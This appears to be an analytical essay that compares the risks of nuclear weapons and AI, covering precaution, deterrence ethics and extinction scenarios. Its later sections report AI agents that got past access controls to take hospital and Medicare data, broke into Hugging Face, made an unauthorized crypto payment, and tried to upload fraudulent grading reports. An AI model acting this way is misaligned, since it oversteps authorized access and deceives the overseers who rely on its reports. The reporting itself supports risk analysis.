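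When people keep a conclusion while its reasons fail one after another, it is fair to suspect that they did not hold it for those reasons. Whether nuclear winter would happen is still a question of physics, whatever people's reasons for believing in it. Landau-Taylor says that activist scientists invented the models and that real fires have since contradicted them. He cites the Kuwaiti oil fires and says that the Canadian smoke of 2017 cleared faster than the models predicted. He does not mention the Australian smoke of 2020, which behaved much as the models predict.

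Taleb and colleagues argue that doubts about climate models are a reason for more caution when ruin is at stake, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. The same argument applies to soot models. If they are unreliable, the real effects could be milder or worse than predicted. But this reasoning cannot show that a war would be ruinous, and it applies equally to uncertainty about what would happen if a country disarmed.

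Landau-Taylor's own account also allows a prediction to be partly right. He credits some of those who feared air war in the 1930s with foreseeing the bombing of cities, though they wrongly expected it to end civilization. He accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time, and that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. Before believing one, he wants "a full argument which covers all of these steps". For nuclear war, good evidence supports most of the steps up to mass death, though the amount of soot is still disputed. His complaint is right about the step from mass death to permanent collapse, which lacks good evidence.

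He also observes that the public loses interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't happened after 20 or 30 years, usually without anyone having refuted the argument for it. If he is right, the decline in nuclear fear since the Cold War is not evidence that the danger went away.

### Nuclear war as the only real case

James Lewis, writing for CSIS, treats nuclear weapons as the one exception but denies that they lend support to other fears. He blames films such as *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove* for teaching audiences that uncontrolled science threatens humanity. He also blames a loss of faith in democratic government and an internet that rewards frightening stories.

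Even if all of that is true, AI could still be dangerous, because explaining why people find a fear attractive does not establish whether the fear is correct. The same films frightened people about nuclear war, which Lewis considers a real threat.

His claim that nuclear weapons are unique is a claim about the past. Before 1945, no technology could ruin civilization. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus five years later. Anyone who concluded in 1933 that no invention would threaten civilization, because none ever had, would have been wrong.

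Lewis is right that evidence about nuclear weapons is not evidence about AI. A faulty chip at NORAD in 1980 has no bearing on whether a future AI system would be safe. The nuclear case shows that a technology can threaten civilization, and people who believe AI is a second example have to argue for that separately.

### Weapons as a separate reference class

Some critics might prefer to leave nuclear weapons out of the comparison because weapons are meant to destroy things. Their danger is therefore no surprise, and they may be a poor guide to technologies built for useful purposes.

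The distinction is reasonable, but critics have to apply it consistently. Anyone who excludes nuclear war from the justified fears must also exclude it from the failed ones, along with the fear of air war. Among Landau-Taylor's examples, that leaves pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming, none of which has brought ruin so far. If the reference class is weapons instead, one of two fears was justified. The share of justified fears is therefore zero or one half, depending on which reference class the critic chooses, and both classes have too few cases for either figure to be a reliable estimate.

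Useful products can also threaten the whole planet. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Researchers reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit the gases. Landau-Taylor mentions their replacement as one example of industrial society solving its problems, and society solved this one because people took a warning seriously. Ozone loss might never have caused ruin, but it was a global danger from products that were not designed to do harm.

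### Whether the rule can tell real dangers from false ones

Even if ruin-based precaution gives the right answer about nuclear weapons, one correct answer cannot show that the rule separates real dangers from false ones. It might call for precaution against false dangers too, as a smoke alarm that sounded during a real fire may also sound whenever someone makes toast.

Taleb and colleagues try to meet this problem by applying the rule only when the harm can spread through a whole system and the risk has fat tails, meaning that one extreme event can outweigh all the ordinary ones together. Crossing the road is dangerous, but the rule doesn't apply to it because one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else's. They also exempt vaccines, and antibiotics if people use them on a limited scale.

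Small-scale nuclear energy passes as well. A meltdown could badly harm a region, but the damage would not spread worldwide, and scientists have studied the risks extensively. Taleb and colleagues would therefore use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power. They would apply the rule to very large amounts, where an unseen risk might become global, and they worry about waste that stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. They give no threshold between small and large amounts, asking only for analysis to ensure that the threat stays local.

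The same test can apply to weapons. A single nuclear explosion is a terrible but local disaster, while hundreds of burning cities could cool the whole planet. Under the rule, the case against large arsenals would therefore be stronger than the case against small ones.

These limits answer the complaint that precaution would have forbidden fire and the wheel, but they do not show that the rule works well in practice. Taleb and colleagues most want to restrict genetically modified crops, which they say could spread uncontrollably and carry a global risk even in small amounts. By 2014 such crops made up almost 90 percent of American corn and 94 percent of soybeans. A 2016 review by the American national academies found no good evidence that food from them was less safe than other food, and no ecological catastrophe has followed.

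Taleb and colleagues would reply, as they do to every appeal to experience, that only a very long history without harm would count. That is consistent, but it means nobody could show within a lifetime that a warning based on their rule was false. They published the rule in 2014, when everyone already knew nuclear weapons were dangerous, so its result for those weapons is not a successful prediction. The doubt about the rule is therefore justified. The nuclear case is a reason to take some fears of ruin seriously, but it doesn't show which ones.

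### What precaution would have advised in 1939

The logical form of the objection is about whether precaution against ruin gives usable advice, so it would stand even if every past fear had been justified. Nuclear weapons are a hard test of this.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested in one. Suppose an adviser who believed in ruin-based precaution had read it. If every country had followed that principle, nobody would have built the bomb. But the adviser could speak only to the American government, and if the United States had held back, Hitler might have become the only leader with nuclear weapons.

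The advice depends on whether a German monopoly would have counted as ruin. Countries usually recover from defeat, but a regime that used the bomb to rule the world indefinitely might have prevented any recovery. If the adviser counted that possibility, both building the bomb and refusing to build it carried some chance of ruin, and the rule forbade both, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes. If the adviser did not count it, the rule required the United States to risk leaving the bomb to Hitler, which few people would accept.

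When supporters of genetically modified crops warn of famine without them, Taleb and colleagues reply that this is like urging the poor to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. This defense of precaution works well when the alternative to the gamble is hardship, but in 1939 the alternative was another gamble that might also have ended in ruin.

The rule may not even have applied in 1939. A single fission bomb could not ruin civilization. The danger came from the thousands of far more powerful weapons that followed, so an adviser would have had to foresee the arms race to object to the first bomb on these grounds.

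The scientists did apply something like the rule to one part of the project. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity by igniting the atmosphere. The calculations ruled out ignition, so nobody had to make that choice.

Ruin-based precaution could not settle what to do while a German bomb seemed possible, but it gave a reason to reconsider once that possibility had gone. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which removed the strongest reason for running the risk. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed.

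### The debate of the 1980s

By 1982 both superpowers had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other's cities many times over, and the choice was whether to keep them. That year the journalist Jonathan Schell gave the best-known argument against gambling with the species in *The fate of the Earth* (Schell, 1982). He admits that scientists did not know whether a nuclear war would kill everyone, but argues that this uncertainty makes no moral difference. Extinction would mean the loss of everyone who might ever live, so the stake is infinite in human terms, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concludes that we "have no right to gamble" and must treat the use of nuclear weapons as if it would certainly end the species.

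Taleb and colleagues later turned this argument into a general rule. *The fate of extinction arguments* (Martin, 1983) identifies another claim in Schell's book, that the system of nation-states is the root of the threat. Schell needs a claim like this because his argument about infinity concerns how bad a nuclear war would be, not which policy makes one least likely. A supporter of deterrence could accept the whole argument about infinity and conclude that governments must keep the weapons because they prevent such a war.

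The American Catholic bishops took a middle position in 1983. They accepted deterrence only conditionally, as a temporary step toward disarmament, according to Sagan's *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*.

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), the philosopher Jeff McMahan tries to supply what Schell's argument lacked. He compares two outcomes, nuclear war and Soviet domination of the West, and argues that war would be far worse, above all because it might prevent future generations from existing. He then compares how the probability of each would change if the United States gave up its nuclear weapons and relied on conventional defence. War would become less likely and Soviet domination more likely. McMahan concludes that disarmament is better as long as the rise in the probability of Soviet domination is not much larger than the fall in the probability of war.

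The condition about the size of the two changes is the weak point. If deterrence carries a 20 percent chance of war over some period, disarmament might reduce that chance by 15 points, and a 15-point rise in the chance of domination would be worth accepting. If deterrence carries only a 1 percent chance, disarmament cannot reduce it by more than one point, while the chance of domination could still rise by 15. McMahan recognizes this, so he argues at length that the risk under deterrence was high, citing false alarms, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and missiles accurate enough to tempt either side into striking first. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) also argues that deterrence raises the risk of nuclear use through blunder or accident.

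Douglas Lackey also argued for disarmament, by counting lives. In a 1982 article, which he restates in *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985), he estimated that a two-sided war under deterrence would kill at least 15 times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. On that estimate, deterrence saves lives only if an attack on a disarmed country is more than 15 times as likely as a two-sided war under deterrence. For example, if the annual risk of war under deterrence were 0.5 percent, the annual risk of attack under disarmament would have to be above 7.5 percent. Lackey did not believe the difference was that large. Supporters of deterrence could answer that the only country ever to suffer a nuclear attack could not retaliate in kind.

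Lackey's second complaint is that deterrence is unfair. In 1985 about a third of the world's people lived in the five countries that he counted as practising deterrence. Everyone else faced the risk of nuclear winter without having chosen the policy, and could not impose a similar risk in return. Even a calculation that favoured deterrence would not answer this complaint.

In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, Goodin (1995) objects to the way strategists treated uncertainty. They told the public that no deterrent is perfect and that everyone must learn to live with some risk of war. Goodin replies that people should not give up on certainty where they can reasonably have it. A country without nuclear weapons can be certain that it will not fire them, but it can still be attacked, and other nuclear powers can still fight each other.

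Gregory Kavka reached the opposite conclusion in a 1980 article. He described a superpower choosing between deterrence, which risks nuclear war, and disarmament, which risks domination by its rival, a lesser disaster but a more likely one. He thought two standard decision rules failed here. Expected utility, the rule behind cost-benefit analysis, needs probabilities that nobody had. Maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignores how likely that outcome is. Kavka instead proposed choosing the option least likely to end in any disaster, and concluded that deterrence was permissible.

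Kavka's principle is most plausible when the two disasters are similarly grave. A patient choosing between two dangerous operations might sensibly pick the one less likely to go badly wrong. But if one operation risks death and the other a lost finger, avoiding "any disaster" is a poor guide. Precaution against ruin favours McMahan if nuclear war would end civilization while Soviet domination would eventually pass, but Kavka's position is stronger if domination might have lasted forever. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, which suggests domination might have been temporary, though a Soviet Union without a rival could have lasted longer.

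Opponents of deterrence also questioned whether disarmament would lead to domination. *The Ethics of the Bomb* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1990) reports their argument that the Soviets were paranoid rather than expansionist. It adds that the main difficulty for everyone in the debate was that nobody knew the probabilities or the size of the harms.

### A worked comparison

A small example with invented numbers shows how much those unknowns matter. A country must either keep its nuclear weapons or give them up while its rival keeps its own. Ruin can come from a nuclear war from which civilization never recovers, or from a tyranny that never ends.

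Suppose that if the country keeps its weapons, the annual risk of nuclear war is 0.5 percent, and one such war in 20 would be ruinous. The annual risk of ruin is then 0.025 percent. Suppose that if it gives them up, the annual risk of a nuclear attack is 1 percent, but only one attack in 100 would be ruinous, because only one side would be firing. That makes the annual risk of ruin from an attack 0.01 percent. The rival would also have a 0.5 percent annual chance of dominating the country and its allies, and one time in 50 the domination would be permanent. This adds another 0.01 percent, for a total of 0.02 percent. The table gives the risk of ruin over a century under these assumptions, and when one of them changes.

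| Assumptions | Keep the weapons | Give them up | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.5% | 2.0% | Give up |
| War under deterrence is half as likely | 1.2% | 2.0% | Keep |
| Domination lasts forever one time in 20 | 2.5% | 3.4% | Keep |
| Domination never counts as ruin | 2.5% | 1.0% | Give up |

Halving a single number reverses the ranking of the policies, and serious estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war differ by a factor of 20 or more. Nobody could use this method to show which policy was safer, either in 1982 or now.

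The example also assumes that the risk of war in one year doesn't depend on what happened in earlier years. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* objects that human choices change the later odds. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow and perhaps to safer decades, while an arms race can make each year more dangerous than the last.

The table compares probabilities of ruin and leaves out infinite harm. This is the natural way to repair ruin-based precaution, but it changes the rule a great deal. Instead of only showing that an action carries a real chance of ruin, someone has to estimate that chance for every option, which is the kind of calculation the rule was meant to avoid. Some philosophers doubt that any repair will work. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, reports an argument by Martin Peterson that a precise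 version of the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule.

The rule is more useful when a government has more than two options. McMahan says his argument allows for a policy better than both deterrence as it stood and complete disarmament, such as a minimal arsenal that deters only nuclear attack. In *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, Baum (2015) looks for a way to keep deterrence without the risk of nuclear winter. Taleb and colleagues also allow for changing an option so that it can no longer lead to ruin.

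Suppose both sides in the example cut their arsenals until only one war in 100 would be ruinous. If the smaller forces deter war as well as the larger ones did, the risk of ruin from keeping the weapons falls to 0.5 percent over the century, lower than any figure in the table. They might not deter as well, because a small arsenal is easier to destroy in a surprise attack.

Sunstein's charge is therefore strongest against an all-or-nothing choice and much weaker against measures such as a crisis hotline or coded locks, which reduce one danger without obviously creating another of the same size. He accepts such precautions as a sort of insurance, and says it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster.

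### Preventive war as a cost of fear

Fear of ruin can also make people more willing to start a war. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, anyone who thought that two nuclear powers would eventually destroy civilization had a reason to stop the Soviet Union from becoming the second. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, a fable about an arms race in a similarly dangerous technology, describes the worry that one holder is bad enough, but there might soon be two, or a dozen.

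Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, concluded that the United States should act before it lost its nuclear monopoly. Russell later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, but in the 1940s he wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. Historians still argue about how far he would have gone. Lackey writes that the United States considered preventive war against the Soviet Union in 1948 and 1954, and against China in 1964, and rejected it each time mainly for military rather than moral reasons.

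Schell's argument about infinity does not rule out such a war. A preventive war that killed tens of millions of people would be a finite harm, and on his reasoning no finite harm can outweigh even a small chance of extinction. Schell would certainly have rejected this conclusion, but a person who believes the stakes on one side are infinite can use that belief to justify almost anything.

The outcome so far counts heavily against the proposals for preventive war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and it and the United States then spent four decades as enemies without fighting a nuclear war. Some of that may have been luck. But a preventive war would certainly have killed a great many people to avoid a war that has not happened.

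Taleb and colleagues are more careful than Schell. They warn that an action meant to prevent ruin may create new systemic risks, and they advise removing a source of danger rather than adding something to counter it. By that standard, preventive war is plainly the wrong kind of precaution. The advice is less helpful about disarmament, because supporters and opponents of deterrence disagree about whether the weapons are the danger or the protection against it.

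### Nuclear power as a cost of fear

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks nuclear fear did its worst damage through the campaign against nuclear power. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), he writes that activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. In his account, they tied reactors up in bureaucracy and drove up their cost, which forced a greater reliance on fossil fuels and helped create today's climate crisis. He wants people who oppose new AI systems to remember how certain those activists were.

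France's experience supports Aaronson's view of what was possible. France built most of its reactors in about two decades and now gets roughly two-thirds of its electricity from them. Other countries stopped building because of accidents and rising costs as well as campaigners, and because private companies in newly competitive electricity markets were reluctant to finance plants that take many years to pay off. Strict regulation has also helped keep reactors safe, so a faster expansion might have brought more accidents. Aaronson probably overstates the activists' role, though even a modest role would have done serious harm.

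If Taleb and colleagues are right about local risks, the campaign against reactors misused precaution, since a reactor accident can ruin a region but not civilization. A critic can still object that the public will not keep to this distinction. People who learn to fear one use of nuclear technology may come to fear every use, and a rule that works only when applied carefully will cause some harm because some people will apply it carelessly.

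Scott Alexander answered Aaronson in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*. He agrees that blocking nuclear power was a mistake and that technology is usually an excellent bet, but he disagrees about how much to stake. The Kelly criterion is a formula for the share of their money gamblers should risk on each favourable bet so that the total grows as fast as possible in the long run. If a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time and a correct guess doubles the stake, a gambler should bet half of their money on heads each time. Betting everything ten times in a row yields about 58 times the original sum on average, but that average combines a 5.6 percent chance of ending with 1,024 times the sum and a 94.4 percent chance of ending with nothing.

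Alexander applies this to technology. If a society tries ten inventions like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly, it suffers some accidents and keeps the benefits of the rest. If it tries ten inventions that could each kill everyone, at the same odds, it has one chance in 1,024 of surviving. The odds are only illustrative, but the example shows how the two fears differ without relying on infinite harm. A society can learn from a failed reactor and build a better one, which it can't do after an invention that kills everyone.

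This is a good reply to Aaronson's use of history, because it explains how opposing reactors could be a mistake while opposing some other technology would not be. But it does not show which kind of technology AI is. Developers can also build a technology in stages and stop if it goes badly, which makes each stage a smaller bet, provided the warning comes before the loss. And some opponents of nuclear power too believed that everything was at stake. They were wrong about reactors, but they could have learned this at the time, since a reactor cannot explode like a bomb and physicists could estimate how far its fallout would travel.

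Aaronson favors some caution. He says he might accept up to a 2 percent chance of existential catastrophe if it let humanity learn the answers to its greatest questions. Schell would have refused at any percentage. A civilization that accepted 35 gambles at 2 percent would more likely than not be ruined, even though a single one may seem tolerable to a curious person.

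## How AI compares as a source of danger

Scott Alexander's distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable bets applies to AI only if AI could cause ruin, as a large nuclear war might. In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, because failures in either field could be catastrophic and irreversible. But critics dispute this claim about AI, so a fair comparison has to start with how each danger would arise and the evidence for it.

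### Purpose

Engineers design a nuclear weapon to produce a certain explosive yield, so one that destroys a city has worked as intended. Companies build AI systems for general use, such as writing software and answering questions, not to end civilization. The fears about AI are that someone might misuse a system to attack power stations or design a pathogen, that people might act on a system's error, or that training might fail to produce the intended behaviour, leaving a system to pursue aims its developers did not want.

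The contrast with AI is weaker for nuclear technology as a whole, since fission also runs power stations. Armed forces also buy AI to fight wars. The strategist Peter W. Singer writes in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that both sides used AI for tracking and targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks.

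Intent to destroy makes each use of a technology more dangerous, but the total danger also depends on how often people use it and how carefully they guard it. A nuclear bomb that detonates over a city kills tens of thousands of people, while almost every use of an AI system is harmless. Everyone who handles a nuclear weapon knows what it is for, so engineers put several switches between its batteries and its detonators, and states keep it under guard. A useful product, by contrast, goes into homes and offices as fast as people will buy it. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, though nobody designs cars to kill. Companies sold chlorofluorocarbons for more than 40 years before chemists warned that they threatened the ozone layer.

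A danger is much easier to prove when it is intended. The first atomic bomb was built to destroy, so its successful test in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 proved that it was dangerous. An AI system that does its job well offers no such proof, and it might take a disaster to provide the proof that critics ask for. People who fear AI can't count this difficulty as evidence for their view, though, because it is just as hard to prove that a harmless product is dangerous.

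### Agency

A nuclear weapon has no goal. It can burn or fall out of an aircraft by accident, but otherwise it does nothing until people, or systems that people built, release it. An AI agent is a program that receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it, such as running code or visiting websites.

In 2026 OpenAI, which makes some of the most capable models, published a case that shows how AI differs from nuclear weapons as a source of danger. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an agent doing a research task requested data from a government website, which blocked the request. The agent eventually got past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether its actions were "ethical" appeared several times in its written reasoning, which developers can read, but the agent carried on.

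Safeguarding against such an agent is harder than safeguarding a bomb. The last switch at Goldsboro had to survive a crash, but nothing on board was searching for a way to close it. A barrier around a capable agent has to withstand many different attempts to get past it, and engineers cannot list these in advance as they can the ways an aircraft might crash. The closest nuclear parallel is the danger from people, such as the officers who rigged their missiles at Malmstrom.

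Some writers think this talk of agency goes too far. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, compares such incidents to a guided missile that veers off course after humans test-launch it, and criticizes observers who see bad intentions in them. He is right that the hospital-data case shows no malice or ambition, since the agent was working on a task OpenAI had given it. But a stray missile does not find a way around an obstacle. An agent without desires could still be hard to contain if its training had rewarded it for getting past obstacles.

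Training may already have taught AI agents to break into computer systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio's suggestion that automated graders had rewarded cheating and hacking in earlier training. When a grader misses the cheating, it gives the reward anyway, which makes the model more likely to cheat again.

AI also changes much faster than a nuclear stockpile. An expert quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* says that nuclear weapons programmes evolve, but "the underlying capacity of the system itself" does not. A well-maintained warhead has about the same yield after 20 years as when it was new. Developers release more capable AI models several times a year, so they may learn little about the next model from a safety test of the current one.

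Nuclear danger also depends heavily on decisions, but people make them. Human judgment can be a safeguard, as it was when Stanislav Petrov doubted the missile warning on his screen and reported it as a false alarm. The hospital-data agent also recorded doubts in its log, but they did not act as a safeguard.

### Mechanism

Physicists could calculate early on how a nuclear weapon would work. In a 1940 memorandum, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls showed that a fast chain reaction in uranium-235 could power an enormously destructive bomb. They were right about the mechanism but badly underestimated how much uranium it would take. They thought about one kilogram might be enough, whereas the Hiroshima bomb contained 64. Later surprises, such as the yield of Castle Bravo, concerned the size of the explosion, not whether there would be one.

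Nobody can similarly calculate how capable an AI system would have to be to threaten civilization, and developers cannot reliably predict from a model's internal structure what it will do in a new situation. Makrehchi counts this opacity as a risk in itself. Biddle complains that the path from a language model to human extinction has remained vague, with some people suggesting a new bioweapon and others suggesting thousands of agents hacking vital infrastructure at once.

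A 2025 study by RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI system could kill everyone by using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. It did not consider whether an AI system would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer writes that his team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

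They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Humans are too numerous and too widely scattered to target directly, and there are not enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The 2022 forecasting tournament set its threshold at fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would require a disease that spared only about one person in 1.6 million. The team still thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to killing everyone it reached. Communities that isolated themselves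 would be the main obstacle to extinction.

They think ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

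According to Scientific American, none of these scenarios could happen by accident. To cause extinction, an AI system would need all of the following:

1. an objective to cause extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missiles or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to keep going after society had collapsed and people no longer maintained it

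A leader who believed a false alarm could start a nuclear war within minutes, without anything like this. On Vermeer's account, a nuclear war is therefore much easier to start than an AI extinction campaign, but less likely to kill everyone.

The need to meet all four requirements is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent, because the last three all depend partly on general ability. A system that met one of those three would be more likely to meet the other two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future system has a 10 percent chance of meeting each requirement. If the four are independent, the chance that it meets them all is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. If the first still has a 10 percent chance but each of the others has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones are met, the total is 0.1 × 0.5^3, or 1.25 percent, which is 125 times as high. Vermeer thinks it plausible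 that somebody could build a system that meets all four, perhaps without meaning to, but does not give a probability.

The study's focus on extinction also leaves out much of what people fear, since civilization could collapse permanently even if some people survived. And three analysts cannot rule out a method they have not thought of, which is a serious limitation if the AI system is more capable than they are. The possibility of an unknown method is a good reason for uncertainty, but nobody can examine such a method the way physicists could examine Frisch and Peierls's memorandum.

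Vermeer rejects the precautionary case for shutting AI down. He argues that a shutdown makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits, and that they should not give up those benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He therefore disagrees with ruin-based precaution itself. He still wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. These measures would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival.

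*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that AI is better compared to nuclear winter than to a nuclear explosion, because it disrupts global systems through uncertain chains of effects, such as disinformation that spreads distrust and synthetic media that damage democratic debate. The essay warns that treating AI as a sudden, total disaster repeats the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race.

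The comparison with nuclear weapons describes the form of the danger well. Nuclear winter would kill most of its victims far from any explosion, and AI could also do its worst damage indirectly. The Federation of American Scientists reached a similar view after 18 months of meetings with experts. Angela Kellett writes in the federation's *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of risks that already exist.

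But the essay's examples are much milder than nuclear winter, the case they are modeled on. In Xia's worst case, famine kills far more people than the bombs do, so a threat like nuclear winter would be no less serious than a direct one. Scientists can calculate how much a given amount of soot cools the Earth, but nobody has a comparable model of how much distrust a society can withstand before it collapses.

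Experts have not agreed on how AI would cause a catastrophe, so their estimates of the danger differ enormously. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99 percent, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun calls every figure a wild guess and thinks AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Biddle reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. Some estimates count only extinction, while others include collapse or a loss of human control. Estimates of nuclear ruin also vary widely, but the people who make them mostly agree about what the weapons do.

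### Evidence

The nuclear record is longer than the AI record, and its contents are closer to the feared disaster.

| Kind of evidence | Nuclear weapons | AI, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Two bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki | AI helps find targets, but ordinary weapons do the damage |
| Tests | More than 2,000 nuclear explosions | Mostly simulations, such as war games played by language models |
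| Incidents | False missile warnings, crises and weapons accidents | Agents that broke into systems or exceeded their instructions |
| Models of ruin | Climate and famine models, with a dispute over soot | Possible routes to extinction, with no agreed model |

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. Forlini calls them all examples of misalignment, meaning that a model fails to follow instructions or takes actions its developer did not authorize and would not have wanted. In one case, a model being tested found the details of someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and made an unauthorized payment from it. Its written reasoning included the argument that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another, a model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

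The case with the greatest political effect was in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* describes the files the agent accessed as "public and non-public". The government did not hear of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. New laws from 2027 may also require companies to report such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026).

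The worry about unwanted behaviour is no longer hypothetical, because a leading company's agents have bypassed access controls during ordinary tasks, against their developers' wishes. These cases also show that developers can be slow to notice. The wallet payment happened on 26 June, but OpenAI didn't find it until September. NORAD identified its false alarms within minutes because other sensors covered the same sky. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its security, blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring.

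The cases described here are still a long way from showing that AI could ruin civilization. None involved an aim to cause mass harm, control of a dangerous physical system, or an ability to manage without people. The false alarm of June 1980 could have become a nuclear war if Carter had believed it and ordered a response, and everyone knew what the missiles would do. Nobody can trace a path like that from a stolen hospital dataset to the end of civilization. The number of cases is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

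The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is very weak evidence of safety. If capable agents have existed for three years, and the risk was the same in each, that record firmly rules out only annual risks above about 63 percent, the level at which the chance of getting through all three years would be 5 percent. For nuclear war, the same calculation over 81 years lowers that limit to under 4 percent. The AI figure is even less informative because it assumes constant risk, and models in 2026 are more capable than those in 2023.

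### AI in nuclear decisions

AI and nuclear weapons are also parts of a single danger, because armed forces use AI in work that informs decisions about war. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, armed personnel were planning to board the ship and aircraft were in the air. Then it emerged that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

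Biddle overstates the danger in writing that the incident could have led to human extinction. China would have had to respond to the boarding with force, both sides would have had to let the fighting grow into nuclear war, and even then some people would probably have survived. The incident was less serious than the warnings of 1979 and 1980, which reported an attack already under way. But in each case a machine produced a false report and people prepared to act on it. This incident also happened in wartime, when leaders have less reason to doubt bad news.

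The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin think today's AI systems could cause a nuclear war in much this way. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they argue that AI could worsen people's mental blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. Slovic concludes in Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear wars may be inevitable unless countries eliminate the weapons, though he also supports measures to reduce the risk in the meantime.

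Petrov's case suggests why the presentation of warning data matters. He doubted the warning partly because he could see that it showed only five missiles. A program that merged all the data into one confident assessment might have hidden that detail. A better program might have recognized that sunlight had caused the alarm and spared him the decision. The United States is modernizing its nuclear command system, and Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how such systems process and verify information. Lin (2025) sensibly notes in *AI and Nuclear Weapons* that adding AI to a task does not in itself make it safer or more dangerous.

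Testing such a program would be difficult. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle. Engineers can train a system on decades of routine satellite readings, but they have very few examples from severe crises and none from a nuclear missile attack.

Singer argues in AI Frontiers that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts people from more realistic dangers. He thinks governments will not hand over the decision to launch, mainly because political leaders do not give up the most important decision of their lives. A system would also have no data on fighting a nuclear war to learn from, and an enemy might manipulate its inputs. An American law calls for a human in the loop, and in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have authority to launch. Singer adds that a study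 of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

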